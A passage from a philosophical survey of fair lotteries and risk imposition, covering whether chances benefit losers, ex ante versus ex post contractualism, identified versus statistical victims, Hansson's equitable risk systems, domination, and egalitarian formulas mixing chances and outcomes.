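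A may still protest as he watches the captain draw again without him. Le Blevennec says A has no legitimate complaint, because his overall chance was as good as anyone's. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, points out that someone who has lost a draw would gladly trade the chance he had for a new one, however small. That explains why A wants to be included in the new draw, but it doesn't show that he should be, since C and D could say the same if they lost.

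His case is much stronger if the ship finds a second buoy. If losing a fair draw used up his claim, he would have no claim to that buoy either, even if nobody else were in the water. Vong's distinction avoids this absurd result, and so does Le Blevennec's rule, which excludes people only from further draws for the same good.

Neither point settles what chance an earlier loser should have when he competes with someone new. Suppose two patients draw lots for a kidney, and the next day another kidney arrives together with a third patient. If the hospital tosses a coin between the loser and the newcomer, the first two patients will each have had a 75 per cent chance overall, and the newcomer only 50 per cent. To give all three the same overall chance of two thirds, the hospital would have to give the newcomer a two-thirds chance and the loser one third. But the loser still has no kidney, and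 he may not see why having been in the first draw should reduce his chance in the second.

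## What a fair chance is worth to the person who ends up harmed

A patient who loses a fair draw for a kidney dies, just as he would have if the doctor had given the kidney to the other patient without a draw. Broome thinks the chance he had in the draw gave him surrogate satisfaction of his claim. But as Wasserman (1996) points out in *Let Them Eat Chances*, a chance doesn't meet the need for the good itself, and it isn't obvious that the loser has received anything.

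Perhaps the chance was itself a good for the patient who lost the draw, even though nothing came of it. Perhaps it was worth nothing to him, but the doctor showed him and the winner equal respect by holding a draw. Or perhaps only outcomes count, and he got nothing. How much he still has to complain about depends on which of these views is right.

### A good, a sign of respect, or nothing

In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson suggests that a chance can be good for someone even if the outcome they hoped for never comes. This goes further than the claim that a chance is good in expectation, which hardly anyone denies. A raffle ticket is worth having before the draw, but on Stefánsson's suggestion, having had one can make your life go better even if you lose.

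Someone who loses a fair lottery may have benefited from the hope of winning, but a false belief that they had a ticket would have given them the same hope. To separate the value of the chance from the value of hope, suppose two patients die on the same night of the same disease. One of them lost a fair draw for a kidney and the other was never in it, but neither ever heard about the kidney. If chances are goods, the patient who lost the draw had a slightly better life, but it is hard to say in what way.

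The same puzzle arises for risks. If a chance benefits someone who gets nothing from it, a risk should harm someone who escapes unhurt. Suppose a factory leak gives each neighbour a 1 per cent chance of cancer, and one neighbour never falls ill and never learns of the leak. It seems more natural to say that the factory wronged him by risking his health than that it harmed him. Similarly, a doctor who denies a patient any chance of a kidney may wrong him without making his life go worse than if he had entered a draw for it and lost.

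Stefánsson can accept this, because his argument for lotteries only requires chances to have moral value, not to be good for the people who have them. He thinks the argument is more attractive if chances are also good for people. But if they aren't, the doctor can't tell the loser that he has received part of what she owed him.

She might say instead that she treated him with respect. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, distinguishes the use of lotteries to express respect, which he associates with Wasserman, from their use to prevent favouritism and from the more controversial idea that they distribute something people care about. A lottery can express respect even if a losing chance is worthless, much as an apology can matter without repairing any damage.

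Fleurbaey (2007) argues in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* that most of our concern for fair lotteries is a concern for impartiality. He thinks that if we knew the doctor's selection was completely impartial, it wouldn't matter whether she used a lottery. He allows that a person's prospects can affect how well their life goes, and then they belong in the measure of final well-being, but he thinks a chance with no such effect adds nothing. Stefánsson lists Wasserman, Nir Eyal and Shlomi Segall among the philosophers who deny that tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it to one patient outright.

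### Coins and genes

People challenged the American draft lottery in 1940 and 1970 because the birth dates had come out in clusters, which suggested that the lots hadn't been mixed properly. Nobody suspected that anyone had intended this or knew whom it would favour. Wasserman begins with Jon Elster's question of whether these selections were unfair if they weren't random.

The value of a fair chance to the person who ends up harmed depends on which kind of probability matters. Epistemic probability is relative to a given body of evidence, such as what the organisers knew. Objective chance, as Spiekermann defines it, is relative to the widest evidence that is or could be available. Before the draft lottery, the men had equal epistemic probabilities of being drafted, but their objective chances may have been unequal if the lots were badly mixed.

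Suppose a doctor can choose between two patients by tossing a coin, by looking at a coin she tossed a minute ago and kept covered, or by testing for a harmless gene that only one of them carries.

| Method | Each patient's probability on her evidence | Objective chance when she decides | Could the loser easily have won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Uncover the coin | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | Yes, a minute ago |
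| Test for the gene | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | No |

All three methods prevent favouritism equally well. According to Spiekermann, Wasserman suggests using facts that scientists are about to discover, such as whether a distant star cluster has an odd or even number of stars. A biased coin would also work if nobody knew which side it favoured. The draft was fair by the standard of preventing favouritism.

If the aim is to give people chances, it is not enough that everyone is equally ignorant of who will win. Broome thinks a candidate has a complaint if winning was "never on the cards", and the patient without the gene could never have won.

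Spiekermann's own test is whether we can truthfully tell the loser that he could easily have won. In one of his examples, a rule gives a good to Y if Y was conceived on an even date, and to Z otherwise. If Y loses, he could only have won by being conceived on another day, almost certainly from a different sperm, and then he would have been somebody else. Another example uses the lottery numbers that once decided where Dutch students went to university. Y and Z, now fifty, have forgotten their numbers, and an official looks them up to decide who gets a scarce good. Z loses. He could have had a better number, but then he would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person. Spiekermann thinks "you could easily have won" would ring hollow to him.

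This is persuasive about conception but less so about the university numbers. Z could have drawn a better number and still been the same man, and Spiekermann only claims that a coin toss gives him a better reason to accept the result. The covered coin's smaller defect is that the patients go on hoping after the matter is settled, but few people would give up much to have the coin tossed again. Equal ignorance therefore seems almost as fair as equal chance when a recent draw could easily have gone the other way, and much less fair when the loser could have won only by being someone else.

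Stefánsson holds that a fresh coin toss can give someone a half chance even if physics determines how the coin lands. This relies on a theory by Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer, who hold that objective chances come from whichever system of rules best combines simplicity, strength and fit with the facts. Such a system would give each side of an ordinary coin a chance of one half.

For chances to be good for people, he needs them to be objective in some sense. Suppose new evidence shows that Daphne is more likely to survive an illness than we thought. She will be glad to hear it, but the evidence hasn't improved her situation, because her chance of survival was always that high.

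### Justifying a risk to each person

Most people harmed by a risky policy have not lost a lottery held for the sake of fairness. A contractualist like Scanlon asks whether we can justify the policy to each of them, by comparing the strongest individual complaint against each option. It is hard to say how strong a complaint is when we don't know who will be harmed.

Ex ante contractualism discounts each person's complaint according to how unlikely they are to be harmed, as judged before we act. A risk is therefore justified if each person could accept it given their own prospects. Ex post contractualism instead gives full weight to the complaint of whoever ends up harmed.

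Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example from Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the others.
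- Vaccine 3 cures 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify from their genes.

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her, and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that we can justify vaccine 2 to all of them. If a child dies, we can say we did what was best for that child when we had to choose. We could not say this to the 1,000 doomed children under vaccine 3, so Frick ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last.

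With vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will also die, and at least one death is practically certain. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than one left with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist will choose vaccine 1 over both the others. She will probably be indifferent between vaccines 2 and 3.

Rüger sides with the ex post view, though he finds Frick's argument seductive. He imagines that we test the children, learn that exactly 1,000 have the fatal gene, and then lose the records. On our evidence, every child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving with vaccine 3. The ex ante contractualist must therefore treat vaccine 3 like vaccine 2, although nothing has changed for the doomed children except that we no longer know who they are.

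In another of his cases, a villain holds twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him fire either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, which are made of heavier glass that will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages. Disfigurement reduces a hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist of either kind would save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain fires at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he fires at the others. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

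She could reply that every hostage would vote for this, but their vote depends on how many of them there are. The more people the villain would disfigure, the smaller each hostage's chance of being in the ordinary box, and the better it looks to let him fire at that box. The person inside loses just as much however many others there are. Contractualists reject utilitarianism because it lets many small harms outweigh one death, yet their own theory has much the same result here.

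### When the victim is already fixed

An ex ante contractualist can avoid this result by asking what each person's objective chance of harm is. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) argues for this using cases taken mainly from Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose his leg. The second will spread dust over California and kill exactly one of its forty million residents, who has an undetected genetic predisposition. On the government's evidence, each Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying, a risk most people would readily accept. But a particular person is already certain to die if the government releases the dust. Steuwer thinks her complaint should count in full even though nobody knows who she is, so Bob should lose his leg.

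In another version of the case, the dust is replaced by a giant roulette wheel in the sky, which will pick one Californian to kill by a truly random process. When the government decides, no particular Californian is already bound to die, so each has only a very weak complaint. Steuwer would allow the wheel, but Otsuka thinks the government should still save the Californian, even though Bob would lose his leg.

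To defend his distinction, Steuwer imagines the president apologising to the victim in advance. She can address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" even if she doesn't know who that is. But if she addresses "the Californian who is going to die" because of the wheel, she is not yet speaking to any particular person.

He adds a case in which a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, one of whom has disease x and the other disease y. The doctor knows that her choice will help one at the other's expense. She would be deceiving herself if she reasoned that their interests coincide because each has a 50% chance of having either disease.

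This also helps with the puzzle about calling people "the winner" and "the loser" of a toss. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* recommends a reading on which, roughly, a policy must offer everyone a better prospect under every description of them. Steuwer needs only descriptions that pick out the same person however things turn out. "The carrier of the gene" does this, but "the loser of the toss" doesn't, since either person might lose. That explains why it felt like cheating to say that the loser of a fair toss never had a chance.

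The drawback is that much may depend on facts we don't have. If vaccine 2 fails because of undetected differences in the children's immune systems, the children it fails to protect never had any more chance than those with the known gene, and Steuwer would have to treat the two vaccines alike. Many real medicines probably fail for reasons like this. Rüger also doubts that there are objective chances between zero and one at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on such chances.

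But ex post contractualists have trouble with chance as well. Suppose instead of the wheel, a separate gun is aimed at each Californian, with an independent one in forty million chance of firing. There is a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies. Because it is possible that nobody does, we can no longer give full weight to the complaint of whoever is killed. Steuwer suggests that an ex post contractualist should discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed.

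He then imagines a gas with a one in forty million chance of killing every Californian. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the complaint of whoever turns out worst off is now almost nothing. If the ex post contractualist ignores that complaint, she permits the gas while forbidding the wheel. If she adds up forty million tiny complaints, it is hard to see how she can keep Scanlon's judgement that we should rescue Jones, a worker getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, even if that makes millions of people miss part of a World Cup match.

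### Deciding as if we knew who would lose

Another argument against the ex ante view doesn't depend on contractualism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, consider choices where one option has a somewhat higher expected value for everyone but leaves those who end up worst off substantially worse off. Their real example is a US task force's 2009 decision about mammograms. Stefánsson gives a simple case with this structure and two equally likely states.

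| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | Ann 39, Bob 60 | Ann 60, Bob 39 |
| Larger gap | Ann 30, Bob 70 | Ann 70, Bob 30 |

Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of 49.5 with the smaller gap and 50 with the larger one, so ex ante Pareto favours the larger gap. But suppose an egalitarian planner would give up one unit of total well-being to raise the worse-off person from 30 to 39. She would choose the smaller gap if she learned that state 1 was the true state, and also if she learned that it was state 2. Because she already knows she would make this choice with full information, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve advise her to make it now, even though she can't tell whether Ann or Bob will lose.

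An ex ante contractualist can answer that full information changes what she can justify. While nobody knows who will lose, she can tell Ann and Bob that the larger gap is the better bet for each of them. Once she knows who will lose, she can't say this to that person. The hostage case makes this me-first reasoning look suspect, because the contractualist could justify a killing by keeping the boxes opaque.

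The argument shows only that your choices under uncertainty should match what you would choose if you knew the facts. It doesn't show that everyone should avoid such gambles. A utilitarian who knew which children would die would still choose vaccine 2, because it gives the million children a total of about 9.99 million units of well-being, compared with 8 million from vaccine 1.

It also casts doubt on tossing the coin, as Fleurbaey's omniscient adviser did. Anyone who thinks the doctor should still toss it needs to explain why full information shouldn't guide her here.

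### One trapped miner or a hundred others

The dispute matters for public spending because we often have to choose between helping an identified victim, someone we know to be in great danger, and helping statistical victims, an unknown few among many people at low risk. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal asks whether it would be fair to spend an entire HIV budget on prevention, because prevention is more cost-effective, and leave patients who already have the virus with no hope of treatment.

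In Frick's version of the miner case, the money needed to rescue Jones, a trapped miner, could instead reduce a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent each. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because none of the others has nearly as strong a complaint as Jones, who faces certain death.

He thinks an ex post contractualist must abandon Jones, since two deaths are worse than one. Rüger replies that the contractualist need not treat the average as certain. She can take into account that the safety measures have only about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two miners.

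Frick admits that his reasoning goes too far if there are a thousand other miners. The safety measures would then save twenty lives on average, but each miner's complaint would be as weak as before. He therefore adds a separate principle about the general loss of well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and points out that an ex post contractualist could add the same principle to avoid paralysing a million children. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, but that making it fit them all may be impossible.

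Stefánsson's single explanation is that survival chances have diminishing marginal moral value. Raising Jones's chance from zero is then worth more than an equal total increase spread among people who are fairly safe. For example, if the moral value of a survival chance is its square root, and rescuing Jones would make him certain to live, the rescue adds 1. Raising one other miner's chance from 97 to 99 per cent adds about 0.0101.

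| Other miners | Average lives saved by safety measures | Moral value of safety measures | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.51 | Rescue Jones |
| 90 | 1.8 | 0.91 | Rescue Jones |
| 100 | 2 | 1.01 | Safety, barely |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10.1 | Safety |

We can therefore favour Jones even if more people die as a result, but only up to a limit. Stefánsson contrasts this with Norman Daniels's view that the concentration of risk on one person should be used only to break ties.

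The explanation also implies that identified victims should get less priority where everyone is in danger. If the safety measures raised the hundred miners' chances from 47 to 49 per cent, the measures would add 1.44 instead of 1.01. This supports Stefánsson's suggestion that a poor country has less reason than a rich one to pay for expensive treatments that save a few patients when the same money could prevent more deaths. He adds that the view doesn't treat anyone's life as worth more than another's, because raising a person's chance from 10 to 20 per cent has the same value whoever the person is.

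As in the raffle for a single kidney, the square root gives too much weight to tiny chances. Stefánsson admits that any declining curve favours giving each of a million people a one in a million chance of living over making one person almost certain to live, even though, if the chances are independent, the first option has only a 63 per cent chance of saving anyone.

Eyal offers a more direct test of what a chance is worth. During a German air raid on a British city, you notice a streetlamp that someone forgot to dim, which makes one house an easy target. You could turn it off at considerable expense, but the bombers would hit another house instead. On Stefánsson's view, you have a reason to pay, because you would be spreading the danger more evenly. Many people will think you would be wasting the money. They should probably regard equal chances only as a way to break ties, which supports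 tossing a coin for the kidney but not letting more people die to save Jones.

Stefánsson also considers two vaccines that are equally good except that one will kill an identified child with a rare mutation and the other will kill one child at random. He would pay extra for the random one. Suppose we choose it, and an oracle then offers to tell us which child will die. Someone who cares about epistemic probabilities would pay the oracle to keep quiet. Stefánsson, who cares about objective chances, can accept the information and use it to make the rest of the child's life as good as possible. But he would have a reason to pay extra for the random vaccine even if the oracle named its victim before we chose, which he concedes is counterintuitive.

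### What the loser can still complain about

When a child dies because vaccine 2 fails, her parents might complain that she died, or that we treated her unfairly. If a chance is a good that partly makes up for not getting what you hoped for, it reduces the first complaint. But the child had a 99.9 per cent chance of living, so she seems to have received more than a patient who loses a coin toss for a kidney, and to have less to complain about. That is odd, because both died. We could say that a losing chance is worth only a small fraction of a winning one, but then it can't reduce the complaint by much.

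If a fair procedure expresses respect, it answers the complaint about unfair treatment but not the complaint about the death. This seems the most plausible view of the coin toss for the kidney. The loser can't say that the doctor ignored him, but he has still lost his life and received nothing in exchange. If only outcomes matter, equal chances don't reduce either complaint, though the doctor's impartiality may answer the charge of favouritism.

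Ex ante contractualists can instead tell the parents that vaccine 2 was the best choice for their child on the evidence we had, without claiming that the chance compensated her. Fleurbaey would object that even people who like taking risks don't like being unlucky, so we can't assume that someone who accepts a gamble also accepts losing it. The contractualists' answer still has some force when the gamble was for the child's own benefit, but it has none for the factory's neighbours if they had nothing to gain from a risk that the factory could have avoided.

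## Sharing an unavoidable burden and creating a new risk

When a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets the only kidney, one of them will go without whatever she does. A military draft is similar if the army needs the recruits, because the lottery only decides who will serve. These burdens are unavoidable. A factory owner whose plant leaks a carcinogen has instead created a new risk, because his neighbours would have faced no danger from the plant if he hadn't built it. He may still have spread the risk evenly among them, and he may cite this in his defence, just as a draft board would.

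Diamond's example doesn't support him, because the two people in it can't both have the good. Suppose instead that a manager can switch on a machine that will kill one of two workers, and can either pick the victim or toss a coin. As in Diamond's example, neither person counts for more than the other, and tossing the coin is fairer than picking someone, but both workers will live if the manager leaves the machine off.

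Equal outcomes require throwing the kidney away in the hospital case, which means both patients die, and leaving the machine off in the factory case, which means nobody dies. If the machine makes nothing of value, leaving it off is better however the coin lands and gives each worker a better prospect, so it is better by both State Dominance and ex ante Pareto. Leaving it off is also perfectly equal ex ante and ex post. Diamond's argument gives the manager a reason to toss a coin if he is going to kill somebody, but it gives no reason to think that killing somebody is permissible.

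Presumably the machine makes something, and we can include this in the earlier arithmetic for Broome's view of the kidney. Let g be the value of what the machine makes and h the loss of one life. As before, u is the unfairness of the unequal outcome and c the unfairness of unequal chances. If leaving the machine off scores 0, running it with a coin toss scores g − h − u, and running it with a chosen victim scores g − h − u − c.

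Suppose h is 100, u is 10 and c is 5. Giving equal chances then affects whether the machine should run only if g is between 110 and 115. Below 110, the machine should stay off even if the manager tosses a coin, and above 115, it would be worth running even if he picked the victim. In the kidney case there is no h to subtract, because the patient who loses the toss would also have died if the doctor had thrown the kidney away.

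### Satisfying claims equally and satisfying them in full

Broome's rule of proportion doesn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose each worker has a claim not to be killed that is as strong as a patient's claim to the kidney. If the manager tosses a coin, he gives each worker a half chance of having their claim satisfied and in the end satisfies one claim and not the other, as the doctor does with the patients.

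| Option | Each person's chance of living | Claims satisfied | Most that anyone could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss for the kidney | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine kills one worker at random | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine may explode and kill both | 1/2 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Machine stays off | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Broome thinks both tosses are somewhat unfair because the outcomes are unequal, but this counts against the toss for the kidney as much as against the machine. The machine's unfairness also disappears if it instead has a 50% chance of exploding and killing both workers. The workers then have equal chances and the same outcome, so on Broome's theory the risk of an explosion is as fair as leaving the machine off, though nobody would say it is as good.

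The main objection must therefore rest on the claims themselves. Broome can make it, because he also holds that claims ought to be satisfied. Piller points out that under this requirement, unlike that of fairness, we can add claims up, so it is better to satisfy more of them. The doctor satisfies as many claims as possible, while the manager satisfies one when he could have satisfied two.

Saunders, who thinks fairness itself requires us to satisfy claims, could call this unfair as well as wrong. So could Wintein and Heilmann, whose theory is about dividing goods but extends naturally to harms. A claim not to be killed looks like what they call an absolute claim, and the manager can satisfy both workers' claims in full.

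They also hold that a claim can't be more than 100 per cent satisfied. If Romeo owes Abram 20 and gives him 30, he has repaid the debt and added a gift of 10. By the same reasoning, a bonus the manager pays to the surviving worker is a gift, and it does nothing to satisfy the claim of the worker who died.

### One death among a thousand people

A benefit to survivors can matter even if nobody knows beforehand who will survive. Suppose a project will kill exactly one of 1,000 people at random and give each survivor a benefit worth 1/500 of a life. If everyone has fifty years left and every year is equally good, that benefit is worth about five extra weeks of life.

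If a life counts as 1 and death as 0, each person has a 0.999 chance of gaining 0.002, for an expected gain of 0.001998, and a 0.001 chance of losing 1, for an expected loss of 0.001. Everyone's prospect improves by 0.000998, so the project is better according to ex ante Pareto. An ex ante egalitarian has no objection, because all the prospects are equal. A utilitarian also approves, because the survivors gain 1.998 in total and the victim loses 1.

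People who judge by final outcomes may disagree. An ex post egalitarian will object to the gap between the victim and everyone else. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's final well-being will narrowly reject the project, because the survivors' gains then total 0.9985 and the victim's loss is still 1.

Spreading the risk matters here because a victim known in advance would have had nothing to gain. But equal chances don't justify the project without the benefit, as we can see by changing who receives it.

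| Who gains | Each person's chance of death | Prospect of each person at risk | Change in total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each survivor gains 0.002 | 1/1,000 | 1.000998 | +0.998 |
| Nobody gains | 1/1,000 | 0.999 | −1 |
| A hundred outsiders share 1.998 | 1/1,000 | 0.999 | +0.998 |

If nobody gains, 1,000 people face an equal chance of dying for nothing. If the benefit goes to outsiders, such as distant shareholders, a utilitarian will rate the project as highly as the original, even though it is worse for every person at risk. An ex ante egalitarian can object that the shareholders' prospects have improved while those of the people at risk have got worse, but only if she includes the shareholders in the comparison, because the 1,000 people at risk still have equal prospects.

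*Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off* argues that a complaint of unfairness depends on how people's fates are connected. On this account, people have competing claims only when one person gains at another's expense, and this happens only with risks that allow some to gain only if others lose. The original project carries this kind of risk. If each person instead had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, everyone's prospect would be the same, but there would be a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and everyone benefits.

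This seems less objectionable, though people who are killed may have just as strong an objection. But it can't be what distinguishes creating a risk from sharing a burden, because one patient gets the kidney only if the other goes without.

### A system that works to each person's advantage

Few real projects compensate exactly the people they endanger. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others' actions, and asks what can override that right.

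In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Nozick thought that ignoring chances below some threshold was hard to reconcile with a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. Hansson allows that a small chance of a great harm may differ from a small harm, but he finds no basis in theories in this tradition for choosing the threshold.

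He reaches his answer by correcting simpler ones. If any greater benefit could justify a risk, a factory could endanger its neighbours' health as long as the rest of the country gained enough. If only a greater benefit to the person at risk could justify it, almost all traffic would have to stop, because I gain nothing when strangers drive past my house. We can allow traffic if we judge the practice as a whole, because we each accept the risk from the other's driving and we both gain.

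That only covers people who impose the same risk on each other. Hansson therefore imagines two factories. You live near the first but use only the second's product, while another person lives near the second but uses only the first's. Each of you bears a risk that benefits the other. To allow exchanges like this, we can require only that the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage.

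This still permits too much. Suppose an upper class leads a protected life while a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The system works to everyone's advantage, but hardly anyone would think it acceptable. Hansson therefore adds that people at risk must get a fair share of the advantages. His final proposal allows us to expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

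This condition doesn't require equal exposure, since a well-paid diver may face ten times the usual risk and have no grounds for complaint. Equal exposure also isn't enough to meet it, because the chemical plant's neighbour faces the same risk as its owner but may get nothing from the plant or from risks that others bear.

The original project easily meets the condition, since all 1,000 people expect to gain equally. So the condition doesn't help the person who dies, unless we judge advantages by how things turn out. Hansson says his proposal needs to be more specific, and "equitable" is probably the hardest word to define. Ex ante and ex post egalitarians will define it differently.

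### Consent and the veto

We could also ask people whether they accept the risk. Consent matters more for a created risk than for an unavoidable burden. A patient who refuses a coin toss can't end the shortage of kidneys, but someone who refuses to take part in the project could stop it and keep all 1,000 people safe.

But this gives everyone a veto. Even if each of the 1,000 people were 99.9 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is only 37 per cent. Hansson points out that you could stop me driving in your town, and I could stop you heating your house with coal because its fumes endanger my health. We would all block each other, in what he calls "a society of stalemates".

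Many contract theorists ask instead what people would agree to in a suitable hypothetical situation. Hansson objects that the answer depends on how those people make decisions about risk. Someone who maximises expected well-being would accept the project, while someone who considers only the worst possible result would reject it because she might die. If we assume that everyone follows the same rule, the justification comes from that rule rather than from the agreement. Contractualists like Scanlon have a similar problem, since they disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome of the risk is known.

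### Unchecked power to impose risks

People can have some say over a risk without each having a veto. In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of the test. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think she was objecting to domination.

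This idea of domination comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Someone dominates you if they can interfere with your choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master isn't free even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Similarly, a company dominates you if it can make your street more dangerous without consulting you or answering to anyone, even if none of its cars ever hits you.

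People can also dominate each other when they face equal risks. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers who endanger each other on the road. Neither driver is more powerful, but each has taken power over the other's life. Benefits don't necessarily remove a person's complaint about being put at risk, either. In 2020, janitors complained that contractors had made them clean offices used by people with the coronavirus without telling them, and the wages they earned hardly answer that complaint.

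Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore supplement Hansson's condition with the requirement that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination. They suggest giving people at risk a role in the decision, ways to contest it, and institutions that hold the decision maker to account. If a company imposes the thousand-person project on its own authority, it dominates the people at risk. If those people choose the project themselves and can stop it later, their chances of dying are the same, but nobody outside the group has such power over them.

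One objection is that this condemns too much. If you throw a frisbee in a park, you impose a slight risk on strangers without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination is always a reason against imposing a risk, but that the benefits of frisbee outweigh it. They don't think the benefits outweigh it in Chandler, but self-driving cars might eventually prevent many deaths, so that claim needs more argument. They also say that domination comes in degrees and depends on the safeguards people have, which may be a better answer. An ordinary driver who is careless can lose her licence or go to prison, so she doesn't act with impunity.

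Unchecked power can also be a problem when a burden is unavoidable. A doctor who may give the kidney to whichever patient she likes has such power over both, and a rule that she must toss a coin takes it away. So domination may explain part of what is wrong when a factory owner or an AI developer endangers people without asking them, but it doesn't explain why creating a risk needs more justification than sharing out an unavoidable loss.

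### What would have happened otherwise

A factory owner may reply that closing the factory would be dangerous too, if people lost their jobs or went without the medicines it makes. Whether he has created a risk depends on the baseline, which is what we think would or should have happened otherwise.

Suppose a disease will kill two of the 1,000 people at random unless everyone takes a vaccine. The vaccine will prevent those deaths but kill one person at random, so taking it reduces each person's chance of death from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. As in the original project, one person in 1,000 dies, and it may be someone who would otherwise have lived. But the vaccine needs no further benefit to justify it, because everyone already faced a greater risk of death.

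The baseline can also depend on when we start. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman able to stop the leak, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. Or she can release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends him in and 10 if she releases the gas.

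Hansson thinks the person deciding could rationally release the gas, because sending in the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. This is hard to accept when releasing it will kill about nine more people on average. But whatever she chooses, by this stage somebody has to bear a risk. If the gas is leaking because the company saved money on maintenance, it could have avoided the danger earlier, so it can't tell the neighbours that the burden was unavoidable. Similarly, someone who thinks a war is unnecessary can agree that the draft lottery is fair and still object that nobody needed to fight.

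*The survival lottery* (Harris, 1975) describes the hardest case. Two patients who will die without new organs argue that doctors should be allowed to kill a healthy person to save them both. Under their scheme, everyone would have a number, and a computer would choose a donor at random whenever doctors needed one. Suppose that two people in every 1,000 would otherwise die from a lack of organs, that everyone is equally likely to be one of them, and that one donor can save both. The lottery then reduces each person's chance of death from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, as the vaccine does.

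The two patients can say that somebody has to die and that the lottery keeps deaths to a minimum, while the donor can say that he was in no danger until the doctors came for him. Harris considers several objections on the donor's behalf, including that killing is worse than letting die and that people have a right to defend themselves. Another answer is that the donor has a claim to his own organs and the patients don't, whereas the kidney in the hospital belonged to neither of the people who needed it. Anyone who gives this answer uses people's existing claims as the baseline. They can't simply use what would happen if the doctors did nothing, because then twice as many people would die.

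## Measures that combine equal chances with equal outcomes

Someone who objects to both unequal chances and unequal outcomes will rank common fate above the coin toss, and the coin toss above the named victim. Purely ex ante and purely ex post views each leave two of these options tied. Economists have proposed several formulas that combine the two concerns. It is easy to write a formula that gives this ranking, but much harder to find one that has no unwelcome consequences in other cases.

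### Scoring the three options

To compare the formulas, we need a measure of how good an unequal distribution is. We can use the same equally distributed equivalent throughout: take the square root of each person's well-being, average the roots, and square the result. For two people with well-being a and b, this is

e(a, b) = ((√a + √b)/2)².

If both people have 0.5, the result is 0.5. If one has 1 and the other has 0, the average root is 0.5 and the result is 0.25. A planner who uses this measure therefore thinks that one person living and the other dying is only as good as both having a quarter of a full life.

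The planner can get an ex ante score by applying e to people's expected well-being, or an ex post score by applying e to the outcome in each state and averaging the results over the states. The planner can also average the two scores.

| | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Named victim | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

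Only the mix separates all three options.

### Why every formula gives something up

Suppose the planner could give both people 0.4 for certain instead of tossing the coin. The toss gives each of them a higher expected well-being, 0.5, so ex ante Pareto favours it. An ex post egalitarian scores the toss at 0.25, and a planner who uses the equal mix scores it at 0.375. Both reject it because these scores are below 0.4.

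Suppose the planner could instead give person 1 a full life and person 2 a well-being of 0.01, both for certain. This scores about 0.30 on all three methods. It is better than the outcome of the toss however the coin lands, so State Dominance rules out preferring the toss. The planner who uses the mix still prefers the toss, because it scores higher, at 0.375.

So an egalitarian who mixes the two approaches violates both principles, while a purely ex ante or ex post egalitarian violates only one. Fleurbaey makes this objection to mixing in general, arguing that it combines the drawbacks of both approaches.

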